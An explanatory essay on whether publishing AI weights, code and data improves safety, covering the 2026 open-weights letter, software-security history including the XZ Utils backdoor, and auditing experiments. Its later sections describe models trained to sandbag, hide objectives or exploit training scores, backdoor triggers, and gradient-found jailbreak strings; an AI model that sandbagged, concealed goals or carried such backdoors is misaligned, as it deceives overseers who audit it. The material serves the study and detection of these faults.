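# Does transparency of source or weights make AI systems safer? Openness, auditability and accountability

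## What can be opened in an AI system, and how might that make it safer?

Openness in artificial intelligence means giving outsiders some or all of a system's code, training data and weights. The weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output for any input. Some developers let customers send questions to a model on the company's servers and keep nearly everything else secret. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model, and a smaller group publishes code and data as well. People have argued for openness on grounds of price, competition and scientific progress. They have also argued that it makes systems safer, because outsiders who can examine a system will find its faults and its maker will then have to deal with them.

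On July 24, 2026, a coalition of companies made the safety case for openness to American lawmakers in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories wrote that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas open weights let a broad community of researchers examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and build safeguards. They cited the history of open-source software, whose human-written code anyone may read and change, as evidence that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also conceded that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

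Most of the 25 original signatories had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia makes the chips that run AI models and publishes its own models, Dell sells servers, Hugging Face hosts models for download, and Meta and Mistral have released open-weight models. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had already argued publicly that models their customers can run in their own data centres would help control costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, and Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. OpenAI and Google do appear, along with Amazon, on the much longer list in a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison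 (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories by August 2. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest, so those interests don't show who is right. It matters more that only two of the letter's ten paragraphs deal with risk and safety, and that those two cite no studies or cases. Their support is the comparison with software, and whether that comparison holds depends on exactly what a developer publishes.

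### The parts of a system

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Human-written instructions that prepare the data and adjust the weights | What the developer trained the model to do well at, and by what method |
| Inference code | Human-written instructions that run the finished model | Which inputs count, and what arithmetic the program performs on them |
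| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Together with inference code, how the model responds to any input a tester cares to try |
| Training data | The texts, images or records the model learned from | Where a bias may have come from; private, copyrighted or planted material |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text | What the operator told the model to do or avoid |
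| Documentation | The developer's description of design, purpose and limits | Which uses the developer intended and which it advises against |
| Test results | The developer's own measurements | Which faults the developer looked for, and which it knew about |

A developer can publish any of these and withhold the rest. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma therefore reject the single scale from "closed" to "open". They propose a matrix in which data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure each have their own degree of openness. This is sensible because an operator can rewrite the system prompt in a minute without changing the weights, so two services that run the same published model may treat their users quite differently.

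Commentators often take weights for a kind of code. R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, a think-tank commentary from 2024, describes open-weight models as systems whose "underlying code" people can inspect. A network with three weights is enough to show the difference. Suppose a lender's program takes two inputs: x₁ is the applicant's yearly income in tens of thousands of dollars, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district and 0 otherwise. The code that runs it has three lines:

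```
h = max(0, w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂)
y = w₃·h
approve the loan if y is at least 1
```

A reader can tell from these lines that income and district are the only inputs to the decision, but not whether living in the district helps, hurts or makes no difference, because w₁, w₂ and w₃ have no values until training sets them.

If training produces the weights 1, 0 and 0.5, an applicant who earns $40,000 gets h = 4 and y = 2, and the program approves the loan wherever the applicant lives. If training instead produces 1, −3 and 0.5, the same income still gives y = 2 outside the district, but inside it gives h = 4 − 3 = 1 and y = 0.5, and the program refuses the loan. Everybody needs an income of $20,000 under the first set of weights, and the second set raises that to $50,000 for people in the district. The code sets the form of the calculation and is identical in both cases, so the different decisions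 come from the weights.

The weights also can't be understood without the code, because the numbers 1, −3 and 0.5 mean nothing to a person who does not know which input each one multiplies. Neither the code nor the weights show where the −3 came from. Finding that out would require the training data, which might be the records of a loan officer who used to reject applicants from the district.

Ordinary source code contains the rule itself, written for people to read, whereas weights are the numbers that training produced. In this toy example the −3 is easy to see, but a large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any has a meaning that a person could write down. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, draws the same contrast. People wrote the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used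 operating system, and developers can read it and reliably rebuild the working program from its source. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, and even its creators have trouble repeating the process. The Initiative even calls comparisons between AI and software "rarely productive", which is a problem for the letter because its safety argument consists largely of such a comparison.

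### Open weights and open-source AI

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the developer withholds everything else. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term. Under the definition the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data ("data information") for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

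Most of the dispute is about the difference between data information and the data itself. The Initiative sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that they are legally free to pass on. For data that is public, or that a third party provides (sometimes for a fee), they must say where to get it. They may withhold data that they cannot share, such as patients' records, provided they describe its origin, its characteristics and how they processed it. The reasons are mainly legal. A patient may consent to the use of a record in training without consenting to its publication. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU copyright law permits training on some copyrighted works without permitting anyone to redistribute them. The Initiative expects that requiring every record would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

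The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, argued that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", since the data is how the model gets programmed, and that a definition which allows secret data makes no sense. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected to the definition on behalf of the older free-software movement. The Free Software Foundation argued similarly, in slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference, that training data should be free so that users can retrain a model from scratch and not merely adjust it. A year after the definition appeared, FOSS Force (2025) returned to two early critics and found that neither had been persuaded. One of them, Amanda Brock of the advocacy group OpenUK, would drop the label and speak only of open data, open software or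 open models.

Both camps have a point, but they have different activities in mind. The Initiative built its requirement around modifying a system, and engineers routinely adapt trained models without the original data. The safety argument needs people to study a system and trace its faults, which is harder when the data is missing. The Initiative itself describes fully open data as the best way to enable study. Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives the example of Olmo, a language model whose developer released data, code and intermediate versions. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

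Few well-known models meet even the Initiative's standard. Volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, and failed Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and a signatory of the July letter, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that came with the data recipe the definition asks for. The Initiative began a series of meetings on the definition's future in November 2026 (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). Under its definition, a system either qualifies as open source or does not. This is useful in law, because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties and someone has to decide which systems count. For judging safety, though, it is more useful to know which parts of a system have been released than whether the system qualifies as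 open source.

### Who may look, and at what

Auditors, the people who check a system systematically against stated criteria, describe their position by the access they have. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the definitions that most suit the present question. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and analyse outputs, and nothing more. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the weights and the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer, and can also train the model further to see what abilities come to light. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the developer's internal test results. Between black and white lie many shades of grey, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible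 answer. (Usage varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on auditing, counts source code as part of white-box access.)

A black-box auditor could catch the bias in the lender's network by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the district. But the two decisions differ only for incomes from $20,000 up to $50,000. An auditor who tested only applicants earning $60,000 would see equal treatment every time and might certify the program as fair, while a white-box auditor would see the −3 at once. Casper and colleagues stress that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result of a black-box test depends on which ones the tester thinks of.

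They also note that Google, lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This is partly right for a trained network. An auditor would have learned less about the bias from the lender's source code than from a few well-chosen applications. But this doesn't show that queries are enough, because the auditor could also ask for the weights.

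*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited, whereas code or documentation might describe something else. This is compatible with the other paper's argument that audits should not stop at black-box access.

None of these kinds of access requires publication. Publishing a model's weights online gives everyone white-box access, but not outside-the-box access. A developer can also let a regulator or a hired auditor work with the weights, the data and the internal tests under a confidentiality agreement, without making any of them public. Casper and colleagues describe a way for auditors to run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it. The July letter contrasts open weights with closed models that outsiders cannot examine, and leaves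 out this middle option.

### From disclosure to correction

Publication alone does not fix faults. The developer has to disclose the part of the system where the fault is visible, and someone with the skill and time has to inspect that part and recognise the fault. That person then has to report it to someone who can act on it. Finally, either the developer has to correct the system, or a court, a regulator or customers have to impose a sanction.

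The lender's case can go wrong at any of these points, and the borrowers are equally badly off each time. The lender may publish the code but keep the weights private, or publish both when nobody has a reason to look. A student may notice the −3 but miss its significance because the documentation calls the second input "field 7". Or the student may understand it and write to an address that no one reads, or the lender may read the message and decide that the district is not worth the trouble.

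As a hypothetical example, if disclosure, inspection, discovery, report and correction each succeed 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole sequence succeeds 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 of the time, or about once in six. Advocates of openness argue that publication improves the odds of inspection and discovery by bringing many inspectors. If fifty people work independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a given fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. This is the best reason to expect the letter's "broad community" to help, but it depends on fifty people actually inspecting the system and on their not all using the same method with the same blind spot.

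More inspectors do not help with correcting faults, however, and open weights make correction easier in one way and harder in another. A company that has downloaded a model can repair its own copy without waiting for the developer, which no customer of a closed service can do. But the developer cannot repair the copies others have downloaded, whereas the operator of a closed service can replace a faulty model for all its users in an afternoon, if it chooses to.

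"Safer" also has more than one meaning. It can mean that fewer faults go undetected. This sense is closest to the letter's argument and the easiest to test, since one can count what inspectors find. It can also mean that people suffer less harm when the system is in use. That depends on whether anyone fixes the faults and on what ill-intentioned users do with the same disclosure, so a release could expose many faults and still increase harm overall. Or it can mean that somebody answers for harm: the maker must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Accountability can come after the harm has happened, as when an applicant from the district takes the lender to court and wins. The harm can also stop without any accountability, if the lender quietly changes −3 to 0.

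The letter contains little on accountability. Its signatories ask lawmakers for computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and restraint in regulating open models, but they do not propose requiring developers to respond to fault reports. The Open Source Initiative deliberately leaves accountability out of its definition, which does not enforce responsible development. It considers regulation for that purpose "a separate conversation".

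## Has open source code made ordinary software more secure?

The July 2026 letter's comparison with software draws on the old ideas that a system's safety should not depend on secrecy and that bugs are soon found and fixed when many people can read a program's code. The record only partly supports these ideas. Outsiders have caught serious flaws because they could read the code, but other flaws remained in public code for years, and since late 2025 AI models have been finding thousands of them.

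### Two principles

The idea about secrecy comes from Kerckhoffs's 1883 article on military ciphers, *La cryptographie militaire*, which required that a cipher stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system, as long as the key is safe. Two correspondents can agree on a new key in minutes, but an army cannot quickly replace its whole cipher system. Designers who follow the rule must assume that the enemy knows the method. They do not have to publish it, as Petitcolas, who put the article online, points out. The rule also does not imply that readers will find mistakes in a published method.

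The claim about readers is much more recent. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) used the history of the Linux operating system and a mail program called fetchmail to argue that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond wrote more fully that with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". So the claim is about people who use a program and work on it, not everyone who could read it. It also fits some bugs better than others. If a mail program loses messages, its users notice and complain, but a security hole usually bothers nobody until an attacker uses it, so someone has to look for it.

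### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

For about two years, nobody who looked at the code reported a serious flaw in OpenSSL, an open source library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. A visitor's computer could check that a connection was still alive by sending the server a short message and stating its length, and the server would send the message back. The server did not check that the stated length was correct. If a visitor sent one byte and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server returned that byte and the next 59,999 bytes in its memory, which could include passwords or its private key.

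The fix was little more than a check that the stated length was true. The faulty version came out in March 2012. The flaw, by then named Heartbleed, became public in April 2014, after researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon had found it independently. Heartbleed is good evidence that publishing code does not by itself ensure that people read it. It is weaker evidence against Raymond's fuller claim, since OpenSSL had many users but very few developers.

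Somebody deliberately hid the fault in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on many Linux systems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), the software engineer Andres Freund described how he found it. He noticed that logins over SSH, the usual way of controlling a server remotely, were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off.

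The attacker hid most of the backdoor in the project's public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the release archives, from which Linux distributors build their packages. When a distributor built a package for an ordinary 64-bit machine, that line ran a script that decoded the test files and altered the build. The resulting library hijacked a function that the SSH server uses to check login keys. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some debugging tools, which made it harder to study.

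A person who had read every line in the repository would not have found the instruction that activated the backdoor. Freund caught it through its behaviour, and a closed program can be suspiciously slow too. Openness helped with the next step, because Freund could compare the release with the repository and follow the altered script back to the disguised files. Most distributions had not yet adopted the bad versions, or had put them only in pre-releases, so the damage was small. But this was a lucky catch, and the malicious release had come from an account that the project already trusted. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, concludes that such projects lack people to review changes and control over who may publish them. (Proving that a running program matches its source is a separate problem, for AI services as well.)

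### AI models as readers

Until recently, few people had the skill and patience to check most public code. AI models have largely removed that limit. In April 2026 Anthropic began giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. It also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in those projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real, but they rated only 1,094 as high or critical.

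By November 2, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 per cent, so thousands of real flaws had survived in code that anybody could read.

Repair has been much slower. Anthropic had by then reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. The maintainers who run these projects had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and released fixes for 629, about 12 per cent of the flaws reported. In May the share was 6 per cent (97 of 1,596). These figures somewhat understate the response, because many reports were recent and Anthropic does not hear of every fix. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be wrong.

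Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost nothing by June, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details. The dashboard now partly addresses this objection by publishing details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended and, for others, cryptographic fingerprints that anyone can use to check the details later.

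None of this is evidence that closed software is safer. Counts of known flaws are a poor way to compare open and closed software because they depend on how hard people have looked as well as how many flaws exist. When Anthropic's partners used the same model to search their own software, much of it proprietary, they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month.

The clearer difference was in repair. By May 22, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Fixes took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the companies were faster because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Firefox fits that explanation. Its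 code is open, but Mozilla pays people to maintain it, and they found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the models and flaws differed, and Anthropic sells the scanning tool, but it suggests that staffing matters more to repair than whether the code is public.

Volunteers also have to separate real reports from worthless ones. Google paused its rewards for flaws in open-source software in October 2026 because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions, most of them invalid (Kelly, 2026, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already ended their reward scheme. One remedy is to filter the reports before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes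 a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Even a finished fix may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases in which developers fixed a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Attackers can also use AI to read code, so the value of publishing it depends on whether attackers or defenders learn more from it. The law professor Peter Swire proposed a model for this in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004). He began with the clichés that there is "no security through obscurity" and that "loose lips sink ships", which cannot both be right everywhere. Each makes sense on its own assumptions. Open-source developers assume that attackers already know the system or can soon work it out, so disclosure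 mainly helps defenders improve it. Armies assume that the enemy would learn a lot from disclosure and that their own side, which already knows the plans, would learn little.

Swire decides which assumptions fit by asking how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attempts. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains that the model rates factors as high or low, without numbers. A hidden minefield may stop an army that gets one attempt, but secrecy protects widely distributed software poorly because an attacker who has a copy can try millions of inputs at home, at no risk, and post the results online.

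The security specialist Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's conclusion that there is no necessary difference between computer and physical security. Aitel argued that people know when somebody has stolen a chair, but often don't know when somebody has broken into their computer. This is a problem for the model, because a defender who has not noticed an attack has no reason to change the defence before the next one.

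The model fits the PHP emergency of October 2026 if we separate the code from knowledge of how to attack it. PHP is an open-source programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. According to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026), researchers noticed several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and they went unfixed. In 2026 the security team Calif used AI to build working attacks. Hiding PHP's source at that point would have done little good, since attackers already had copies.

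Few people knew the method of attack, so the finders told the PHP Foundation privately, which gave the largest web hosts time to prepare before the fix came out on October 21. After that, secrecy was no longer useful, because the owners of millions of other servers had to learn that they needed the update. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported attacks that same day. The secrecy had mostly held, though Amazon detected some attacks before the announcement. The mass break-ins that many expected did not follow, though many servers remained unpatched.

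InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. In an open project, the fix itself may be such a clue, so maintainers have less time between publishing it and seeing someone exploit the flaw.

### Projects that closed their code

Some software owners decided that publishing their code now favours attackers. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its main code in April 2026. Pumfleet's *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* compared open source to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault". On Swire's test, Cal.com has a better case for secrecy than PHP, because attackers cannot practise on a private copy of code that runs only on the company's servers. However, the Linux news site It's FOSS noted that the code Cal.com was running already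 differed greatly from the code it published, with major rewrites of login and data handling. Attackers and any friendly reviewers who read the public version were therefore studying a partly different system, so closing it took less away from both than the announcement implies.

NHS England, which runs the country's health service, told staff to make all code repositories private by default from May 11, after people with access to Mythos Preview reported flaws to it. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) gives estimates of nearly 200 to over 850 repositories closed, and adds that independent researchers had already archived the code.

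Three days after the deadline, the British government's digital service and its technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which recommends the opposite. The guidance accepts that published code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and that AI may increase the effect. But it attributes most of the risk to the flaws themselves and to slow repair, and notes that attackers can probe a running service without its source. It advises departments to close code only where they can identify the attacker, what publication adds and how harm would follow. This seems right to me as a default for maintained code, though the guidance includes no measurements of how much publication helps attackers.

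Developers may close code for reasons other than security. In *Closing Up*, the developer Saidi (2026) cited dwindling feedback and a dislike of supplying free training data for AI models.

### What carries over to a trained model

The code that trains or runs an AI model is ordinary software, so publishing it has the same benefits and limits as publishing the code of OpenSSL or PHP. Any competent programmer could see the missing check in OpenSSL once somebody had pointed to it, but a mistake in a large model's weights is not visible in this way. People may also find it harder to agree on what counts as a fault in a model. Outside firms could confirm Anthropic's findings by reproducing them, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently next time.

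Models are also harder to repair precisely than software. The OpenSSL patch changed only a few lines, but retraining a model can change many of its weights, so the developer has to test again for side effects. Maintainers of a software project can check a corrected line sent by an outsider, but they would have to evaluate a retrained model as a new system.

A corrected model, like PHP's update, reaches only people who choose to install it. The owner of a web server wants the fix, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it can keep the old version.

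AI models, like ordinary software, need maintainers who fix problems. A company may have more paid staff than a volunteer project, but it doesn't have to assign any of them to repairs.

Kerckhoffs's rule carries over as advice to designers, who should assume that an attacker may obtain the weights. But a cipher whose method is public still has a secret key. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any safeguards trained into them are published too, and an attacker can try to remove them with further training.

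## What do auditors find with access to the weights that queries miss?

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for faults inside it as well as ask it questions. Looking inside has sometimes helped in experiments with planted faults, but well-designed queries have often done as well or better. Government testers who downloaded open models have mostly just asked them questions.

### The blind spot of queries

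Suppose an attacker has given a language model a backdoor that activates when three particular tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) appear in a row. If the model's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens and the attacker chose the three at random, there are 262,144³, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, possible triggers. An auditor who tries a million random triples has about one chance in 18 billion of finding the right one. Trying a million random texts of 1,000 tokens, each containing 998 overlapping triples, raises the chance to only about one in 18 million.

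After a million clean tests on randomly sampled inputs, an auditor can still say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the kind sampled. This figure describes average behaviour. It does not cover the inputs used by whoever planted the trigger, because that person will not choose them at random.

Most faults are much easier to trigger than this, if somebody thinks of the right question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, about politically sensitive subjects in several languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so an auditor who asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

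Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows an auditor's questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Queries to a commercial service also test the model together with any filters the operator has added, so the auditor cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal.

### What white-box access adds

A common tool for examining a network's intermediate values, or activations, is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise something from them, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with only query access can look for flattery in the model's answers, but one who can see the activations can also check whether a probe can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, that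 is better evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics than any number of harmless replies, though it isn't proof, since a more powerful classifier might succeed. If the probe succeeds, the model may still not use the information.

The weights also allow an auditor to compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. The lender's network from the first section has the weights 1, −3 and 0.5. At an income of $60,000, the program approves applicants from both inside and outside the district, so queries show no bias. But the gradient at that income is 0.5 for each extra $10,000 of income and −1.5 for the district, so living there lowers the output as much as earning $30,000 less a year.

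Search algorithms repeat this step many times, changing the input each time in the direction that makes the output worse. This works very well on images, because a pixel can get slightly brighter. Words have no in-between values, so for language models the algorithms use gradients to guess which substitutions are worth trying. They often produce gibberish that makes a model misbehave and that no human tester would have typed. Some of these strings also work on models whose weights are secret. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on open models, so open weights can help both testers and attackers find faults in closed systems.

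Gradients can miss things too. An applicant in the district who earns $20,000 gets h = 0, and small changes in either input leave it there, so the gradient is zero and doesn't reveal the −3. Gradients may also miss a well-made backdoor if two of its three trigger tokens have no more effect than none.

Further training can bring out abilities that a model does not show in tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute in which one team trained some models to do worse on tests than they could, and another team tried to identify them. Queries did not reliably expose these models, because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker one. Probes did better, but they also raised false alarms about harmless models with odd habits of speech. Further training on a single correctly answered question fully restored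 the hidden ability. Some of the honest models improved as well, so the method was less useful for identifying the deceptive models than for restoring their performance. Auditors can use this method without holding the weights. OpenAI let customers train GPT-3.5 further through its own servers, and a developer could give auditors the same service under contract.

If a developer made a model by training an existing one further, an auditor with the weights of both can run the same text through each and compare the activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used this comparison to infer the subject of the extra training, much more accurately than methods that relied on prompts. The technique is promising for open models, many of which are built from other open models. But training on one narrow subject leaves unusually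 clear traces, and a fault that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### How much access does an audit need?

Casper and colleagues want audits to go beyond queries, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats queries as the minimum. It ranks queries above training data and training code because the same data or code can produce many different models, depending partly on chance. Bias in the data is therefore only a reason to suspect bias in the model. Queries also let auditors reuse the same test after the developer changes the model's internal design, and they let the developer keep its trade secrets.

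*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts, however, that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices, and often little about how to fix a fault. It also counts access to the weights as access to the finished model, so the objection to data and code does not apply to evidence from the weights. It opposes demanding everything by default, and proposes treating the audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more an auditor needs.

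Let f be the model and let g(f) measure how far the model is from meeting some requirement, so that it complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For a rule against unequal treatment of two groups,

g(f) = |approval rate in group 1 − approval rate in group 2| − η,

where η is the largest gap the rule allows. The auditor starts with a presumption, say that the model complies, and gives it up only if the evidence would be very unlikely were the presumption true. How unlikely is a matter of choice. It sets the share of compliant models that the auditor will wrongly accuse.

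Suppose the law allows the lender a gap of 5 percentage points in approval rates. The auditor submits 100 typical applications from the district and 100 from outside it, and the program approves 50 of the first group and 60 of the second. The measured gap is 10 points, with a standard error of about 7 points. The 5 points above the legal limit could easily be due to chance, so the auditor has to pass the lender. With 2,500 applications from each group and the same approval rates, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the auditor can reject the presumption that the lender complies.

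If the auditor had presumed that the lender was breaking the rule, the 200 applications would not have been enough to clear the lender, and it would have failed the audit until it supplied better evidence. The presumption determines who bears the burden of proof and who gains from secrecy. A New York City law on hiring software requires "statistically significant" bias audits without saying what the auditor should presume. If the presumption is compliance, employers do best by handing over as few records as possible. The phrase also doesn't suit an audit that finds no bias, because a test that fails to reject a presumption does not confirm it.

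This framework also resolves much of the dispute about access. The New York rule concerns selection rates, which an auditor who knows what typical applicants look like can estimate with queries alone. But a requirement may instead forbid the model from ever doing something. Then g(f) depends on the worst output over all possible inputs, so a three-token backdoor violates the requirement even if it barely changes any average. Random queries can't show that such a requirement is met. An auditor has to search the model more cleverly, and the weights may help with that.

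### Experiments with planted faults

To test whether access to the weights helps in practice, researchers plant a fault in a model and see which auditors find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in training and to conceal this. Four teams with different kinds of access looked for the hidden objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Four teams are too few to show how much the access mattered, and researchers cannot repeat the experiment with people who already know the answer.

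Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh each time. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with its target and usually had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

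| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The agent sets instructions and asks questions | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The target continues a piece of raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent supplies the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

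The three best tools are all black-box, and they did well only when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent was left to apply the same techniques unaided, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

White-box tools had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. Honesty steering did particularly badly because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

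One model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label), and in 14 with a second model trained to describe activations in words. But the agent also succeeded in 15 runs with text completion. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. None of the white-box tools helped expose this. User sampling, which has the model write a user's message, exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to ask how the model treated people from different companies.

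These results are evidence against the idea that looking inside a model is always better than questioning it, but weaker evidence against open weights. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling require control over the exact text that goes into the model. Chat services may not give customers that control, but anyone who runs a model on their own computer has it. Publishing the weights can therefore improve even a black-box audit.

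The average success rate was 22.2 per cent on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat on these targets by more than about 2 percentage points. A stronger agent might make better use of the white-box tools. When the agent audited a model that cheated at programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed the agent features about the format of programming problems, but it kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

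In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) compared the two kinds of access more directly, on much smaller networks. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict who would die within a month. In most networks they planted an unusual relationship, such as a risk that rises once one laboratory value passes 6. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explain each network and gave it a tool for running calculations. In some runs the tool contained the weights, and in others it only returned the network's predictions.

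Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs where there was one, and described it as accurately without the weights as with them. Separately, when it tried to read the weights without running any calculations, it became unreliable as the networks grew. Another network was trained on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. Astra found this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. In six runs on a network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights.

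An ordinary script found the same group in under a second using only predictions, but it set the age limit at 70 instead of 65, and its designers already knew roughly what they were looking for. Only repairing the network required the weights, and Astra was worst at that. When it corrected the risk for the women farmers, it also changed the predictions for other patients by more than the instructions allowed.

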